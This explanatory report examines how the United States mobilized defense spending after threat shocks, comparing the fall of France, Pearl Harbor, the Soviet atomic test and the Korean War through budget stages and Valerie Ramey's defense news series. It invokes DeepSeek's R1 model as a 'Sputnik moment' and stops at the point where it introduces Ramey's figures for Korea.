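# Threat shocks and national mobilization, from Pearl Harbor and Sputnik to DeepSeek

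## What is a threat shock, and how can a mobilization be measured?

Several times since 1940, the United States has raised its spending on arms or technology soon after a sudden alarm about a rival. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The responses ranged from converting the economy to war production to starting a handful of new programs. Commentators revived the Sputnik comparison in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that rivaled leading American ones. They called it a "Sputnik moment", meaning a rival's technical success that is said to call for a national response. Comparing such episodes requires a few fixed terms and a way to measure the response in numbers.

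A threat shock is a sudden event that makes a country's leaders or public believe that a rival is more dangerous than they had thought. Because the definition depends on a change in belief, a false alarm can cause a shock, and a rival can grow stronger for years without causing one. An attack shock comes from an invasion or armed attack, either on the country itself or on another country. The invasion of South Korea was an attack shock for Americans. A capability shock comes from evidence, without an attack, that a rival can do something new. Sputnik is the standard example. The two types can overlap, since Americans also learned at Pearl Harbor how far Japanese carrier aircraft could reach. This report counts such events as attack shocks.

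A mobilization is a large, fast, government-directed shift of a nation's resources toward meeting a threat. The Second World War is the extreme American case. At the peak, defense took nearly 90 percent of federal outlays and more than a third of GDP, according to the Congressional Research Service. How far a mobilization can go depends partly on latent capacity, meaning the workers, factories, equipment, money and knowledge that a country has but is not yet using for that purpose. An example is a car factory that could make aircraft engines but is still making cars.

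### From request to payment

There are no agreed thresholds for a "large" or "fast" mobilization. Both size and speed are hard to measure because public money passes through several stages, and a headline figure may come from any of them.

The President first sends Congress a proposed budget. In *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, calls this proposal the starting point for what Congress does. McClure and Yding (2025) describe the next steps for defense in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Defense Spending News*. Subcommittees in the House and Senate hear officials and draft a bill, each chamber amends and passes its own version, a joint committee usually settles the differences, and the President signs. The result is an appropriation, which is legal permission to spend a sum. Officials then commit the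 money, mostly by signing contracts, and budget documents call these commitments obligations. The last stage is an outlay, when the government pays. The Congressional Research Service points out in *A Defense Budget Primer* that the defense budget can be defined by any of these stages, so two accurate figures for the same year may differ.

Congress can often provide money quickly through a supplemental appropriation, which adds to the regular budget during a fiscal year. McClure and Yding cite a supplemental defense bill that reached the House on March 11, 2005, and became law on May 11.

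Paying the money out takes much longer. In an example from the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Sequester impacts 101 budget authority and outlays*, Congress appropriates $3.2 billion for a submarine in one year, and the Treasury pays it out over seven. Since the 1950s Congress has required the armed services to obtain funding for the whole cost of a ship or aircraft in the year they order it, so appropriations jump while outlays lag. Placing orders also takes time. The economist Valerie Ramey (2011), in *Identifying Government Spending Shocks*, notes that at the start of a big buildup of strategic weapons the Pentagon spends at least several months deciding what it needs, and then more time choosing contractors. Briganti, Brunet and Sellemi (2026), in *Why Does GDP Move Before Government Spending?*, found that recent defense contracts, weighted by dollar value, had a mean length of 4.2 years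 and a median of 5.4.

War shortens the delay between news about defense spending and the peak in spending, but does not remove it. McClure and Yding studied the days on which Congress passed defense bills between 1947 and 2019, mostly after ordinary budget fights. They found that spending did not move at first and peaked three to four years after the news. In Ramey's estimates for 1939 to 2008, which include the Second World War and Korea, government spending peaks six quarters after the news.

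Official statistics add a further delay. The national accounts, which are used to calculate GDP, count a half-built bomber as part of the manufacturer's inventory and record it as government spending only on delivery. Briganti and colleagues found that contracts run about three quarters ahead of recorded defense procurement, and authorizations to spend three to four quarters ahead of recorded government spending. During the Korean War, contracts rose sharply in the third quarter of 1950 while recorded procurement climbed gradually.

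This can badly mislead anyone who looks for a shock in the spending figures alone. Ramey tested a standard statistical model that relies on those figures. It placed the big surprise from the Korean War in early 1951, although the press had forecast the spending increase by August and September 1950. It also showed almost no reaction to the attacks of September 11, 2001 until the second quarter of 2003.

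The Defense Department began fiscal year 2026 with $382.4 billion that Congress had appropriated earlier and the department had not yet committed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*. The Congressional Research Service also reports that a July 2025 law gave defense another $156.2 billion and five years to commit it. A good part of what the Treasury spends on weapons in the year after an alarm therefore pays for decisions made before it.

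### Three ways to measure the response

The most familiar measure is the change in spending as a share of GDP. It allows comparison across decades despite large increases in prices and the size of the economy, and it shows how much of the nation's resources went to the mobilization. But the share also depends on GDP. If defense spending doubles from $50 billion to $100 billion while GDP grows from $1,000 billion to $1,200 billion, the share rises only from 5 percent to 8.3 percent. In a recession, the share can rise even if spending doesn't. The numerator is normally either outlays or spending as recorded in the national accounts, so the measure also has all the delays just described.

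Measuring the time from event to appropriation avoids those delays, because the measurement ends when Congress acts. The American battleship *Maine* sank in Havana harbor on February 15, 1898. *Defense News Shocks, 1889–2015* (Ramey, 2016), a chronology compiled from old newspapers, cites a *Washington Post* report of March 9, about three weeks later, that the House had voted unanimously for $50 million for defense. The response was much slower after a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* on May 7, 1915, with 128 Americans among the dead. Congress did not finish voting money for much larger forces until about September 1916, some sixteen months later. But that interval could as well be measured from the outbreak of war in Europe in August 1914, and trouble with Mexico increased the amount voted for the army. Elapsed time means little unless the money can be tied to the event, and it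 does not show whether the sum was large.

Where the evidence exists, the best of the three measures is the difference from what the government had already planned. In June 1950, just before the invasion of South Korea, *Business Week* magazine expected defense spending to stay at about $15 billion a year. By August it expected spending to more than triple by fiscal year 1952. Little else could have changed so much in two months, so most of the gap must reflect the war. Ramey makes the same comparison for September 11, using the White House budget office's forecasts of April 2001 and February 2002. The later forecast is well above the earlier one, but the ten months between them leave more room for other causes.

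### Ramey's defense news series

Ramey applied this idea to more than a century of American history. She used the press of the time to estimate each defense news shock, which is the change an event caused in the present value of expected defense spending. She relied on *Business Week*, which often printed detailed predictions, for most of the period from 1939. She relied on newspapers for the early decades and again after 2001, when the magazine became less informative.

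Ramey did not rely on government figures alone, because official documents often appeared too late to show what people expected at the time, and officials sometimes deliberately understated the cost of military action. In August 1965, several senators were forecasting a much more expensive war in Vietnam than the Johnson administration admitted to. In February 2003, a month before the invasion of Iraq, the White House forecast still assumed there would be no invasion, though many people expected one. She used official budgets where press coverage was ambiguous.

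Present value is needed because news of this kind concerns several years of spending, and a dollar due in five years is worth less today than a dollar due next year. If an event adds A dollars a year for T years, and the interest rate is i, the first year's addition is worth A/(1+i) today, the second year's A/(1+i)^2, and so on. Call the total PDV, for present discounted value. Multiplying the whole sum by (1+i) and subtracting the original sum cancels every term but two, leaving i × PDV = A − A/(1+i)^T. Dividing by i gives the formula that Ramey used in many cases:

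PDV = (A/i)[1 − 1/(1+i)^T]

Ramey's entry for late 1915 illustrates the formula. That November, President Wilson's administration called for spending $2 billion on the army and navy over five years. The *New York Times* reported that keeping the forces as they stood would have cost $1 billion, so only the other $1 billion counted as news. Ramey assumed it would be spread evenly over the five years, which makes A $0.2 billion, and used an interest rate of 4 percent, about what long-term government bonds then paid. A/i is 0.2/0.04, or 5. The bracket is 1 − 1/1.04^5, or about 0.178, and multiplying the two gives $0.89 billion.

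To compare shocks across time, she then divides each one by the previous quarter's GDP. A shock can be negative, as when the armistice of November 1918 cut expected spending. She counts an event in the last week or two of a quarter toward the next quarter, so the invasion of South Korea on June 25, 1950 falls in the third quarter.

The weak point is T, the number of years the extra spending is expected to last. If readers in 1915 had expected the extra $0.2 billion a year to last ten years, the same formula would give $1.62 billion; if they had expected it to last forever, it would give $5 billion. The interest rate matters much less over five years, since halving it to 2 percent raises the answer only to $0.94 billion. Ramey generally assumes that the public looks no more than three to five years ahead. Even for Korea and the fall of the Berlin Wall, she assumes no more than ten years, because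 people could not know what would have happened otherwise. The series will therefore tend to understate changes that prove lasting.

She writes that conflicting and incomplete forecasts forced her to make "many judgment calls". For example, cost estimates for a 1934 naval program ranged from $750 million to $1 billion, and she used the midpoint. She calls her figure for the 1918 armistice very rough, and she did not have time to search the period between 1907 and 1914 carefully.

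Ramey's news variable is also less useful for studying Sputnik and later alarms. It accounts for 55 percent of the variation in the growth of defense spending per person from 1947 to 2008, but only 8 percent when the sample starts in 1955, after the Korean War. Ramey concludes that the series is not informative for the later period. Its entries for those years are still a useful record of what the press expected, but they need checking against the budgets.

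Economists have since tried to rely less on judgment. *High-Frequency Cross-Sectional Identification of Military News Shocks* (Amodeo and Briganti, 2025) uses share prices. Lockheed Martin gets about 71 percent of its sales from the Defense Department and Boeing about 30 percent, so news of a bigger defense budget should raise Lockheed's share price more. The paper compares many contractors in this way to estimate the percentage rise in defense spending that investors expected after each of 12 events between 2000 and 2023. People still have to choose the events, and the method assumes that investors expect listed and unlisted contractors to gain equally. But it covers years after 2015, when Ramey's series ends.

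### What would have happened anyway

Spending that rises after an event might have risen anyway. The amount a shock added is the difference between what the government spent and what it would have spent without the shock. Nobody can observe the second amount, which historians and economists call the counterfactual.

Sometimes defense spending is already rising before the shock. Ramey found that press estimates of defense spending were soaring even before Pearl Harbor, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the attack's effect. The state of the economy can also distort the measurement. McClure and Yding observe that the business cycle may not cause wars, but it can still affect how much a government decides to spend on them. They cite Defense Secretary Robert Gates, who told the armed services in 2010, with American troops still fighting in Afghanistan, to expect closer scrutiny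 because of the country's economic and fiscal troubles.

Some proposals also predate the alarm. Armed services and their allies in Congress usually have requests ready, and a frightening event is a good time to make them. In 1896, as worry about Cuba was growing, Congress voted money for three battleships. Ramey left that bill out of her series, partly because she found it hard to link to a military event. A looser rule would have counted it as a response to the Cuban crisis.

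Budget totals can also understate an alarm's effect. If Congress was about to cut the defense budget by a tenth and an alarm persuaded it to hold spending level, the alarm had a large effect, but the totals would show no change.

The best way to avoid these mistakes is to compare forecasts from just before and just after an event, and to check whether anyone had already asked for the money. Even so, the baseline can be doubtful. The $0.89 billion for 1915 is measured against a baseline in which the army and navy stayed exactly as they were. But in January 1915, four months before the *Lusitania* sank, Congress was already debating a naval bill that would have added $56 million. Some of Wilson's extra billion would probably have come without the sinking, but we can't calculate how much from the formula.

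## Did Pearl Harbor start the American war economy?

In *The End of the Great Depression 1939-41*, Gordon and Krenn (2014) conclude from the press of the time and new quarterly estimates of GDP that the American economy went to war in June 1940, eighteen months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941. If they are right, the largest mobilization in American history began with the defeat of France. In the more familiar account, the United States stayed at peace and largely unarmed until Pearl Harbor, then turned its factories over to war. Some economists have also dated the war economy from the attack. Gordon and Krenn quote Christina Romer's view that fiscal policy "contributed almost nothing to the recovery before 1942", and similar remarks by Bradford De Long and Lawrence Summers.

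### Small forces and idle factories

The U.S. government spent about $1.5 billion on defense in 1939. Harrison's *World War II* (2019) puts American military spending that year at 1 percent of GDP, compared with 15 percent in Britain and 23 percent in Germany. The Army had 187,893 men, while Belgium, as Charles Kirkpatrick points out in *The Requirement*, had 650,000 under arms. The air corps had only 1,200 bombers and fighters, many of them obsolete, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *FDR's Fifty Thousand Airplanes* (2009). Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996) describes soldiers on maneuvers carrying broomsticks instead of rifles and using trucks in place of tanks.

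President Franklin Roosevelt had been asking for more defense spending since January 1939, and Congress had granted what he called a minimum program. The German invasion of Poland that September changed American plans very little. Ramey's defense news series records only $0.7 billion for that quarter. In January 1940, Roosevelt asked for about $2 billion for defense for the fiscal year starting in July.

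The country did have a great deal of unused capacity, because the Depression had left workers and plants idle. Gordon and Krenn estimate that in early 1939 the economy was producing 22 percent less than it could have at normal peacetime rates. Steel mills ran at 39.6 percent of capacity in 1938. In December 1939 a woman in Pittsburgh saw smoke billowing behind her house and learned that a steel mill was there and had just started up for the first time in ten years.

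These estimates of slack are uncertain. Nobody can observe what an economy could have produced, so Gordon and Krenn drew a trend line from the late 1920s to 1950. They acknowledge that capacity may have grown more slowly than the trend during the 1930s, when firms invested little, which would mean there was less slack than they estimate. The official 1940 unemployment rate of 14.6 percent also counts people in government relief jobs as unemployed. For 1941, counting them as employed lowers the rate from 9.9 to 6.0 percent. Still, many of these people were ready to leave relief work for better-paid jobs in industry.

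### The fall of France

Germany invaded France and the Low Countries on May 10, 1940. Six days later Roosevelt (1940), in *Address Delivered by President Roosevelt to the Congress, May 16, 1940*, asked for $896 million immediately and permission to sign contracts for another $286 million. He wanted to raise industry's capacity from somewhat more than 12,000 aircraft a year to at least 50,000. Much of the speech described what the Germans had shown they could do with armored columns and parachute troops, and he gave flying times from possible enemy bases to American cities. The invasion of France was an attack shock, but Americans also learned a good deal from it about German capability.

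Part of Roosevelt's request brought forward spending that was already planned. The Army had a program for buying equipment over three or four years, and Roosevelt now wanted to complete it immediately.

On May 31, Roosevelt asked for another $1.28 billion in his *Message to Congress on Appropriations for National Defense* (Roosevelt, 1940). On July 10, after France had surrendered, he asked for $4.85 billion in a second message of the same title (Roosevelt, 1940). The money was to equip a land force of 1.2 million men, hold reserve weapons for another 800,000, and buy 19,000 more aircraft. The three requests came to $7.3 billion in eight weeks, more than three and a half times the January figure.

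Congress went along, authorizing an 11 percent expansion of the navy on June 14 and raising this to 70 percent that summer. Gordon and Krenn estimate that a supplemental appropriation in August brought the defense total to 10 percent of GDP. In September Congress passed the first peacetime draft. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, later wrote in his *Biennial Reports* that the War Department's requests had been cut before May 1940, but that Congress readily voted billions afterwards.

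The money came so easily, Kirkpatrick explains, because almost everyone agreed after the French army's collapse that the United States needed a powerful army and navy. Americans had thought the French army among the strongest in the world. Isolationists could support a buildup as a defense of the Western Hemisphere, but they did not agree to help Britain, let alone fight. In his July message, Roosevelt promised not to send American men to take part in European wars.

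### Rearmament before Pearl Harbor

Foreign orders had already begun to enlarge the arms industry. Britain and France were buying American aircraft before May 1940, and Roosevelt credited these orders with most of the previous year's growth in production capacity. Harrison notes that Britain first spent its dollars on building arms plants because the United States had so few. Britain was running out of dollars by the winter of 1940–41. The Lend-Lease Act, which Roosevelt signed on March 11, 1941, allowed him to send weapons without immediate payment to any country whose defense he considered vital to American security. Congress then voted $7 billion to carry it out, and almost $6 billion more in October.

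The government also made it less risky for American firms to build arms plants. A 1940 law let companies deduct the cost of a new munitions plant from their taxable income over five years instead of sixteen. In other cases the government paid for the plant itself. Continental Motors, a nearly defunct car company with a large empty factory, signed a contract in September 1940 to adapt an aircraft engine for tanks, and the government paid to refit the building. Chrysler built a tank plant in seven months and began mass production there in March 1941. At Richmond, California, the industrialist Henry Kaiser's workers laid the keel of their first cargo ship on April 14, 1941, less than four months after a bulldozer started work on bare mudflats.

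According to the Office of Facts and Figures' *Report to the Nation* (1942), an official account written for the public, the annual rate of defense spending was $2 billion on July 1, 1940, $6.2 billion on January 1, 1941, $10.6 billion on July 1, 1941, and almost $20 billion on December 1, 1941. The rate rose nearly tenfold in the seventeen months before the attack. The number of people on active military duty rose from 458,000 to 1.8 million in the year to June 1941.

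Civilians gave up little at first because arms production largely used idle capacity. Gordon and Krenn found that private spending rose from 70.8 percent of what the economy could produce in the second quarter of 1940 to 76.4 percent in the third quarter of 1941. Over almost the same period, total government spending roughly doubled as a share of GDP. They estimate that the economy reached full output only a few weeks before Pearl Harbor, after which making more arms would require making fewer civilian goods.

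### France and Pearl Harbor in one unit

Ramey's series allows a direct comparison of the two shocks.

| Quarter | Main news | Ramey's defense news shock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1940, first | – | none recorded |
| 1940, second | Germany defeats France | $31.6 billion |
| 1940, third | – | none recorded |
| 1940, fourth | Estimate of next year's needs rises from $10 billion to $15 billion | $4.9 billion |
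| 1941, first | Lend-Lease | $7 billion |
| 1941, second | Roosevelt calls for an all-out effort; fighting spreads in the Atlantic and Crete | $44.3 billion |
| 1941, third | – | none recorded |
| 1941, fourth | Production plans grow in the autumn; Japan attacks Pearl Harbor | $97 billion |
| 1942, first | – | none recorded |

The shock for the last quarter of 1941 is about three times that for the fall of France. It equals roughly three quarters of a year's GDP, compared with a little under a third for France. But much of it came before the attack. In August 1941 the press expected defense spending of $20 billion in the current fiscal year, and Ramey assumes it expected $24 billion in each of the next three, or $92 billion in all. By late October *Business Week* was reporting that Washington was seriously discussing $50 billion a year, which raises her total to $170 billion. Expected spending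 had already risen by $78 billion about six weeks before Pearl Harbor.

A few days after the attack, some senators guessed that the war would cost $200 billion. Ramey had not recorded the autumn increase separately, so she measured the whole change from August to December, $101 billion before discounting. Only about $23 billion of that came after October.

Her figure for France is probably somewhat high because she subtracts the earlier plan of $2 billion only in the first of four years. Subtracting it in all four would lower the shock from $31.6 billion to about $26 billion, still slightly more than the December part of the Pearl Harbor quarter.

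That does not prove that the fall of France mattered more. The October forecasts were so high partly because people in Washington thought a shooting war was imminent, so the forecasts already included some of the cost of the war that Pearl Harbor brought about. Ramey records further shocks of $29 billion and $66.2 billion in the second and third quarters of 1942, as Americans learned how long and expensive the war would be. There would have been little reason for either shock if the United States had not entered the war.

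Ramey's large entry for the spring of 1941, $44.3 billion, is less reliable than it looks. In May Roosevelt declared an unlimited national emergency, and *Business Week* took his speech as the signal to put armament ahead of ordinary business. But Ramey compares the spending expected in May with a March baseline made up mostly of appropriations, and she includes a fourth year of spending that the baseline leaves out. That extra year accounts for $22.6 billion of the entry.

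### Money ahead of machines

By the start of November 1940 Congress had appropriated $15 billion for defense, but officials had signed contracts for only $8 billion of it. The government spent Lend-Lease money even more slowly. By the end of 1941 it had spent $1.2 billion of the nearly $13 billion appropriated, and exports barely exceeded $600 million. The Maritime Commission, which oversaw merchant shipping, had signed contracts for 999 ships by the beginning of December. Builders had laid keels for 272 of them and delivered 123.

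Machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, were one of the worst bottlenecks because every new arms factory needed them before it could make anything. The industry was close to capacity in April 1940, a month before the German offensive, and by January 1941 its factories were running around the clock. One company in Springfield, Vermont, a town of 5,000 people, made 5 percent of the country's machine tool output. After France fell, it quoted delivery times of six months, then eight, then a year. In May 1941 the company's owner said that "the demand is now infinite", and *Fortune* magazine reported that the town's two hotels were full of buyers anxious about their orders.

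Materials ran short too. Steel mills ran at an average of 97.3 percent of capacity in 1941, a higher rate than in 1942. Aluminum went to aircraft first, and makers of kettles and zippers got what was left. Workers were less scarce. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the number of unemployed just before Pearl Harbor at 3.4 million, while Gropman gives five million for the end of the year.

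The armed services did not know what they needed. *Rounding Out Defense Organization*, a chapter of the Budget Bureau's official history of the war, calls their first figures for raw materials "practically worthless". The prewar mobilization plan had put the military's need for copper at 25,000 tons, but by August 1941 civilian officials thought it was nearly a million. Roosevelt had called for 50,000 aircraft a year, but according to Gropman nobody told the commission responsible for getting them built which types to order.

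Washington was also reluctant to cut civilian production. In July 1941 Leon Henderson, who ran the agency for prices and civilian supply, ordered cuts in future car production because carmakers were using up steel. The Office of Production Management, whose staff came largely from industry, objected that the decision belonged to it, and in August Roosevelt gave it Henderson's powers over civilian supply. Officials still limited car production, and in the fall they ordered it cut by half. In October they stopped nonessential building and banned copper from most civilian goods. They also ordered steel capacity expanded by 10 million tons a year, but some people in government and industry resisted because they feared a glut if war never came.

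### What December 1941 changed

Kirkpatrick reports that in 1941 more than 80 percent of Americans expected the country to enter the war, and about as many opposed entering it immediately. Congress was much more willing that summer to provide money than to commit men. On August 12 the House voted by only 203 to 202 to keep the men drafted in 1940 beyond their original one-year term. Some members of its military committee argued that the crisis was less grave than it had been a year earlier. Less than two weeks after the vote, a supplemental appropriation of more than $6 billion became law.

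On December 8 the House voted for war with Japan, with only one member against. Congress soon widened the ages for military service to 20 through 44. On December 17 unions and employers agreed to have no strikes or lockouts, though thousands of unauthorized strikes followed over the next few years. Before the attack, *Business Week* had expected only a feeble price-control law; afterward it thought the administration would get roughly what it wanted. Even so, the historian John Morton Blum, whom Gropman quotes, cites surveys from the spring of 1942 indicating that some 17 million Americans opposed the war "in one way or another".

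Industry also changed quickly. In January 1942 Henderson ordered an end to passenger-car production for the rest of the war, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Roosevelt Builds the Arsenal* (2013), and the last cars came off the lines in February. Carmakers went on to build tanks and trucks and more than half of the country's aircraft engines. Roosevelt set targets of 60,000 aircraft and 45,000 tanks for 1942, and 125,000 aircraft and 75,000 tanks for 1943. American factories built about 96,000 aircraft in 1944, their best year, so they never met the 1943 aircraft target.

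Central control took longer. Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 and gave its chairman authority over all production. That month, General Marshall summed up the Army's position: "now we've got all the money and no time." Officials had managed scarce materials mainly by giving important orders a priority rating, which moved them ahead of other orders. That works only while there is enough material for the highly rated orders, and Gropman notes that the system eventually broke down. In March 1942 Army officers warned that the country would end up with "guns without gun sights, tanks without guns" because factories were using scarce materials on the wrong things. The government later allocated steel, copper and aluminum among their users. Disputes between agencies still kept reaching Roosevelt until May 1943, when he set up the Office of War Mobilization and backed its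 director.

### Cause, or the end of political limits?

Harrison's figures are the best evidence that Pearl Harbor started the war economy. Military spending rose from 1 percent of GDP in 1939 to 2 percent in 1940, 11 percent in 1941, 31 percent in 1942 and 42 percent in 1943. About three quarters of the increase came after 1941. But some of the spending in 1942 and 1943 resulted from decisions made before the attack. On the day of the attack, the navy already had 15 battleships, 11 aircraft carriers and 193 destroyers under construction.

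A forecast made just before the attack gives a rough idea of what would have happened without it. On November 29, 1941, *Business Week* expected defense output of $28 billion in 1942 and at least $42 billion in 1943. Actual defense spending was about $51 billion and $84 billion. This comparison suggests that the rearmament already under way would have reached about half the actual level, or around a fifth of GDP in 1943, and that the war after Pearl Harbor accounted for the rest. The figures are not fully comparable, because the magazine forecast output rather than spending and assumed that prices would not rise. Pearl Harbor added much less if the baseline is the $50 billion a year under discussion in October.

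Any such baseline assumes that the danger would have continued to look serious. In early August 1941 *Business Week* wrote that German difficulties in Russia might shorten the war, and advised businessmen to consider an earlier drop in arms orders. The draft survived by one vote that month. If the autumn had been calmer in the Atlantic and the Pacific, Congress might have kept funding ships and aircraft while sending many of the soldiers home.

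Pearl Harbor therefore did not start the American war economy, but it may have doubled its eventual size. The fall of France had already led to the appropriations, the draft and many of the factories, but it had not persuaded Congress to declare war or the administration to shut down whole civilian industries. Shutdowns were less necessary until late 1941 because the economy could still make more of both arms and consumer goods. The attack came within weeks of that spare capacity running out, so the effects of public anger and full factories are hard to separate. Before the attack, officials had already ordered car production cut by half, so some civilian cuts were coming anyway.

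The Army's planning also suggests that the earlier decisions were important. In July 1941 Roosevelt asked the services what it would take to defeat the country's potential enemies. The Army's answer, the Victory Plan, called for a force of 8.8 million, close to the wartime Army's peak of about 8.3 million. The plan overestimated the number of divisions, however. It called for more than 200, and the Army formed only 89, partly because so much equipment went to allies under Lend-Lease.

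## Why did the Korean War raise the defense budget when the Soviet atomic bomb had not?

On September 23, 1949, President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. On June 25, 1950, North Korea, a Soviet ally, invaded South Korea. Truman was president and the Soviet Union was the rival both times, but defense spending rose sharply only after the invasion. After the Soviet test, Truman kept the defense budget at about $13 billion. In the fiscal year that began a few days after the invasion, Congress voted the Defense Department about $48 billion.

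These nine months allow a rough comparison between a capability shock and an attack shock, but the type of shock was not the only difference. By the time of the invasion, officials had spent a winter thinking about the Soviet bomb and had drafted a case for rearming, the economy was recovering from a recession, and several of Truman's advisers had changed. The United States also sent troops into battle after the invasion, which costs money whatever a government concludes about its rivals.

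### The Soviet bomb and a shrinking budget

Truman had decided to cut defense spending before he knew about the Soviet test. In the spring of 1949, the Budget Bureau, which prepared the president's budget, expected a recession and annual deficits of $4 billion to $8 billion for four years. The armed services had been planning on $15 billion for fiscal year 1951. On July 1, Truman told them they would get about $13 billion, according to *The Formative Years*, an official history from the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

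On September 9 the CIA told the White House that air samples from the North Pacific contained abnormal radioactivity. American officials had always expected the Soviets to build a bomb, but no intelligence estimate had put it this early. The news disturbed Washington more than it did the public.

The Soviet atomic test did not change the defense budget. A week after Truman announced the test, the National Security Council, his main forum for foreign and military policy, discussed the planned defense cuts and accepted them. Its staff had written the paper under discussion before the test became generally known. Edwin Nourse, the chairman of Truman's Council of Economic Advisers, told the meeting that large deficits were "no less a risk than our diplomatic or military risks". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the armed services, at first recommended only a careful review of civil defense.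 In January 1950 Truman asked Congress for $13.1 billion for defense.

Some officials thought the Soviet atomic test had changed little. *Domestic Politics, International Pressure, and Policy Change* (Fordham 1997) cites a secret State Department review from October 1949 that found no sign of a change in Soviet foreign policy. Someone underlined that passage in red in Truman's copy. George Kennan, one of the department's leading Soviet experts, wrote in February 1950 that it was "of no fundamental significance" that the bomb had arrived a year or two earlier than expected. Officials had been expecting the Communists' October 1949 victory in China for even longer.

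Truman did approve more spending on atomic weapons, but the best-known increase had been requested before the Soviet test. In May 1949 the Joint Chiefs asked for greater production of uranium and plutonium for bombs. Truman approved the expansion on October 19, at an estimated cost of $319 million over three years, and released $30 million for preliminary studies. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's history concludes that news of the Soviet bomb came too late to play a significant part in the decision.

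The hydrogen bomb is a better example of the Soviet test's effect. Physicists had known since 1942 that fusing hydrogen might release far more energy than splitting heavy atoms, but had given the work low priority. After the test, a few of them pressed for an all-out effort. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made nuclear weapons, consulted a committee of leading scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer, and all advised against it. Some had moral objections to such a destructive weapon, while others doubted that it would work or did not want to divert resources from existing bombs. The commissioners also voted three to two against. But the Joint Chiefs argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have such a bomb if the United States did not.

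On January 31, 1950, the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, was explaining his objections at the White House when Truman interrupted to ask, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone present agreed that they could, and Truman approved the project. In March, after the physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying for the Soviets, Truman made the project a matter of the highest urgency. Officials expected the work to cost about $95 million up to a first test in 1952.

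These sums were small compared with the defense budget, and most were outside it because the Atomic Energy Commission paid to develop and make the bombs. Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, liked atomic weapons partly for this reason. He could rely on bombers and bombs while cutting the more expensive ground and naval forces. Truman's response to the Soviet bomb was therefore compatible with a smaller defense budget.

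The test had some effects elsewhere. *Business Week* reported on October 1 that an effort in the House to cut military aid to Europe had faded, according to press extracts collected by Ramey. In April 1950 Johnson asked Congress to add $350 million to the defense budget for aircraft and antisubmarine forces, citing the Soviet explosion among his reasons. But the request was for less than 3 percent of the budget. A more immediate reason for it was that General Dwight Eisenhower, who had helped prepare the budget, had just told a Senate committee that the budget was perhaps $500 million too small.

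### NSC-68, a plan without a price

The Soviet test also led to a paper that became important later. On the day he approved the hydrogen bomb, Truman told the State and Defense Departments to reexamine American policy in view of the Soviet Union's new atomic capability. Paul Nitze, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff, led the group that wrote the reply, which reached Truman on April 7, 1950. It became known as NSC-68, its number among the National Security Council's papers.

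Nitze's group argued that Soviet leaders wanted to dominate the world and were building the forces to do it. They estimated that the Soviet Union devoted 13.8 percent of its resources to defense, compared with 6.5 percent in the United States. They also estimated that it had 175 divisions, while the American army had ten. If war came in 1950, Soviet forces could overrun most of Western Europe. The United States had relied on its atomic weapons to deter such an attack, but by mid-1954 the Soviets would probably have about 200 atomic bombs and the aircraft to deliver them. Each side could then devastate the other, so an American threat to use atomic weapons against a conventional invasion would be less believable.

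The group considered four policies. They rejected a preventive war as morally repugnant and unlikely to bring a quick victory, and they thought a retreat to the Western Hemisphere would eventually leave the United States alone against a stronger enemy. They expected that continuing existing programs would mean gradually losing strength relative to the Soviets. They recommended the fourth policy, a rapid buildup of conventional and atomic forces by the United States and its allies, though they did not claim that war was imminent.

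They also gave no cost estimate. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, later wrote that the omission "was not an oversight". A figure might have led officials to reject the paper, and working one out would have delayed it and made the services quarrel over their shares. The group did discuss costs informally. Poole (1998), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*, reports that they thought the defense budget should grow from $13 billion to $35 billion or even $50 billion a year. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's history gives their preliminary figure as $35 billion to $40 billion.

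Acheson wrote in his memoirs that the paper was meant to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" into letting the president decide and then carrying out the decision. Johnson was harder to persuade. When Nitze began to outline the paper's conclusions to him on March 22, Johnson shouted that the State Department was trying to force his hand, and the meeting ended after fourteen minutes. He signed the paper two weeks later, after the Joint Chiefs and the civilian heads of the three services had endorsed it.

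Truman did not approve NSC 68 at once. On April 12 he asked for details of the programs and their probable cost, saying he would not "buy a pig in a poke". He added the Budget Bureau and the Council of Economic Advisers to the officials reviewing it, and their staffs disagreed with each other. The council's staff thought the country could afford substantial new programs without serious damage to living standards, but worried that Congress and the public might not accept them. The Budget Bureau's staff thought Nitze's group had exaggerated the military side of the contest. They thought the Soviets' best weapon outside Eastern Europe was popular anger at poverty and inequality, as in China, and that more American divisions would do little about it. Kennan also objected that the threat was mainly political.

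Truman continued to promise economy in public, telling reporters on May 4 that the next defense budget would be smaller than the current one. Johnson's provisional limits for fiscal year 1952 were slightly below the administration's request for 1951, even after he raised them on June 1. Six days later, Johnson told colleagues to assume that Truman would not approve much more than $13 billion in future years.

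### The invasion and the money

North Korean troops crossed the border on June 25. By June 30 Truman had committed American ground, sea and air forces to defend South Korea. The first American battalion to meet the North Koreans, on July 5, was soon retreating in disorder. The next day the Joint Chiefs asked for 108,500 more people in uniform, and Johnson and Truman agreed immediately.

Congress was still working on the peacetime budget for fiscal year 1951, which it completed on August 28. Three supplemental appropriations for the Defense Department followed.

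| Appropriation for fiscal year 1951 | Date | Amount for the Defense Department |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular budget | August 1950 | $13.3 billion |
| First defense supplemental | September 1950 | $11.7 billion |
| Second defense supplemental | January 1951 | $16.8 billion |
| Third defense supplemental | May 1951 | $6.4 billion |
| Total | | $48.2 billion |

For fiscal year 1952, Truman asked for a military program of about $60 billion. As in 1940 and 1941, the money was slow to reach factories. *Business Week* estimated in December 1950 that the government could pay out no more than $20 billion for defense in the fiscal year then under way. By the following June the program was about 25 percent behind schedule, partly because the services had not decided what they wanted to buy.

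Ramey's defense news series gives the same contrast in terms of expected spending.

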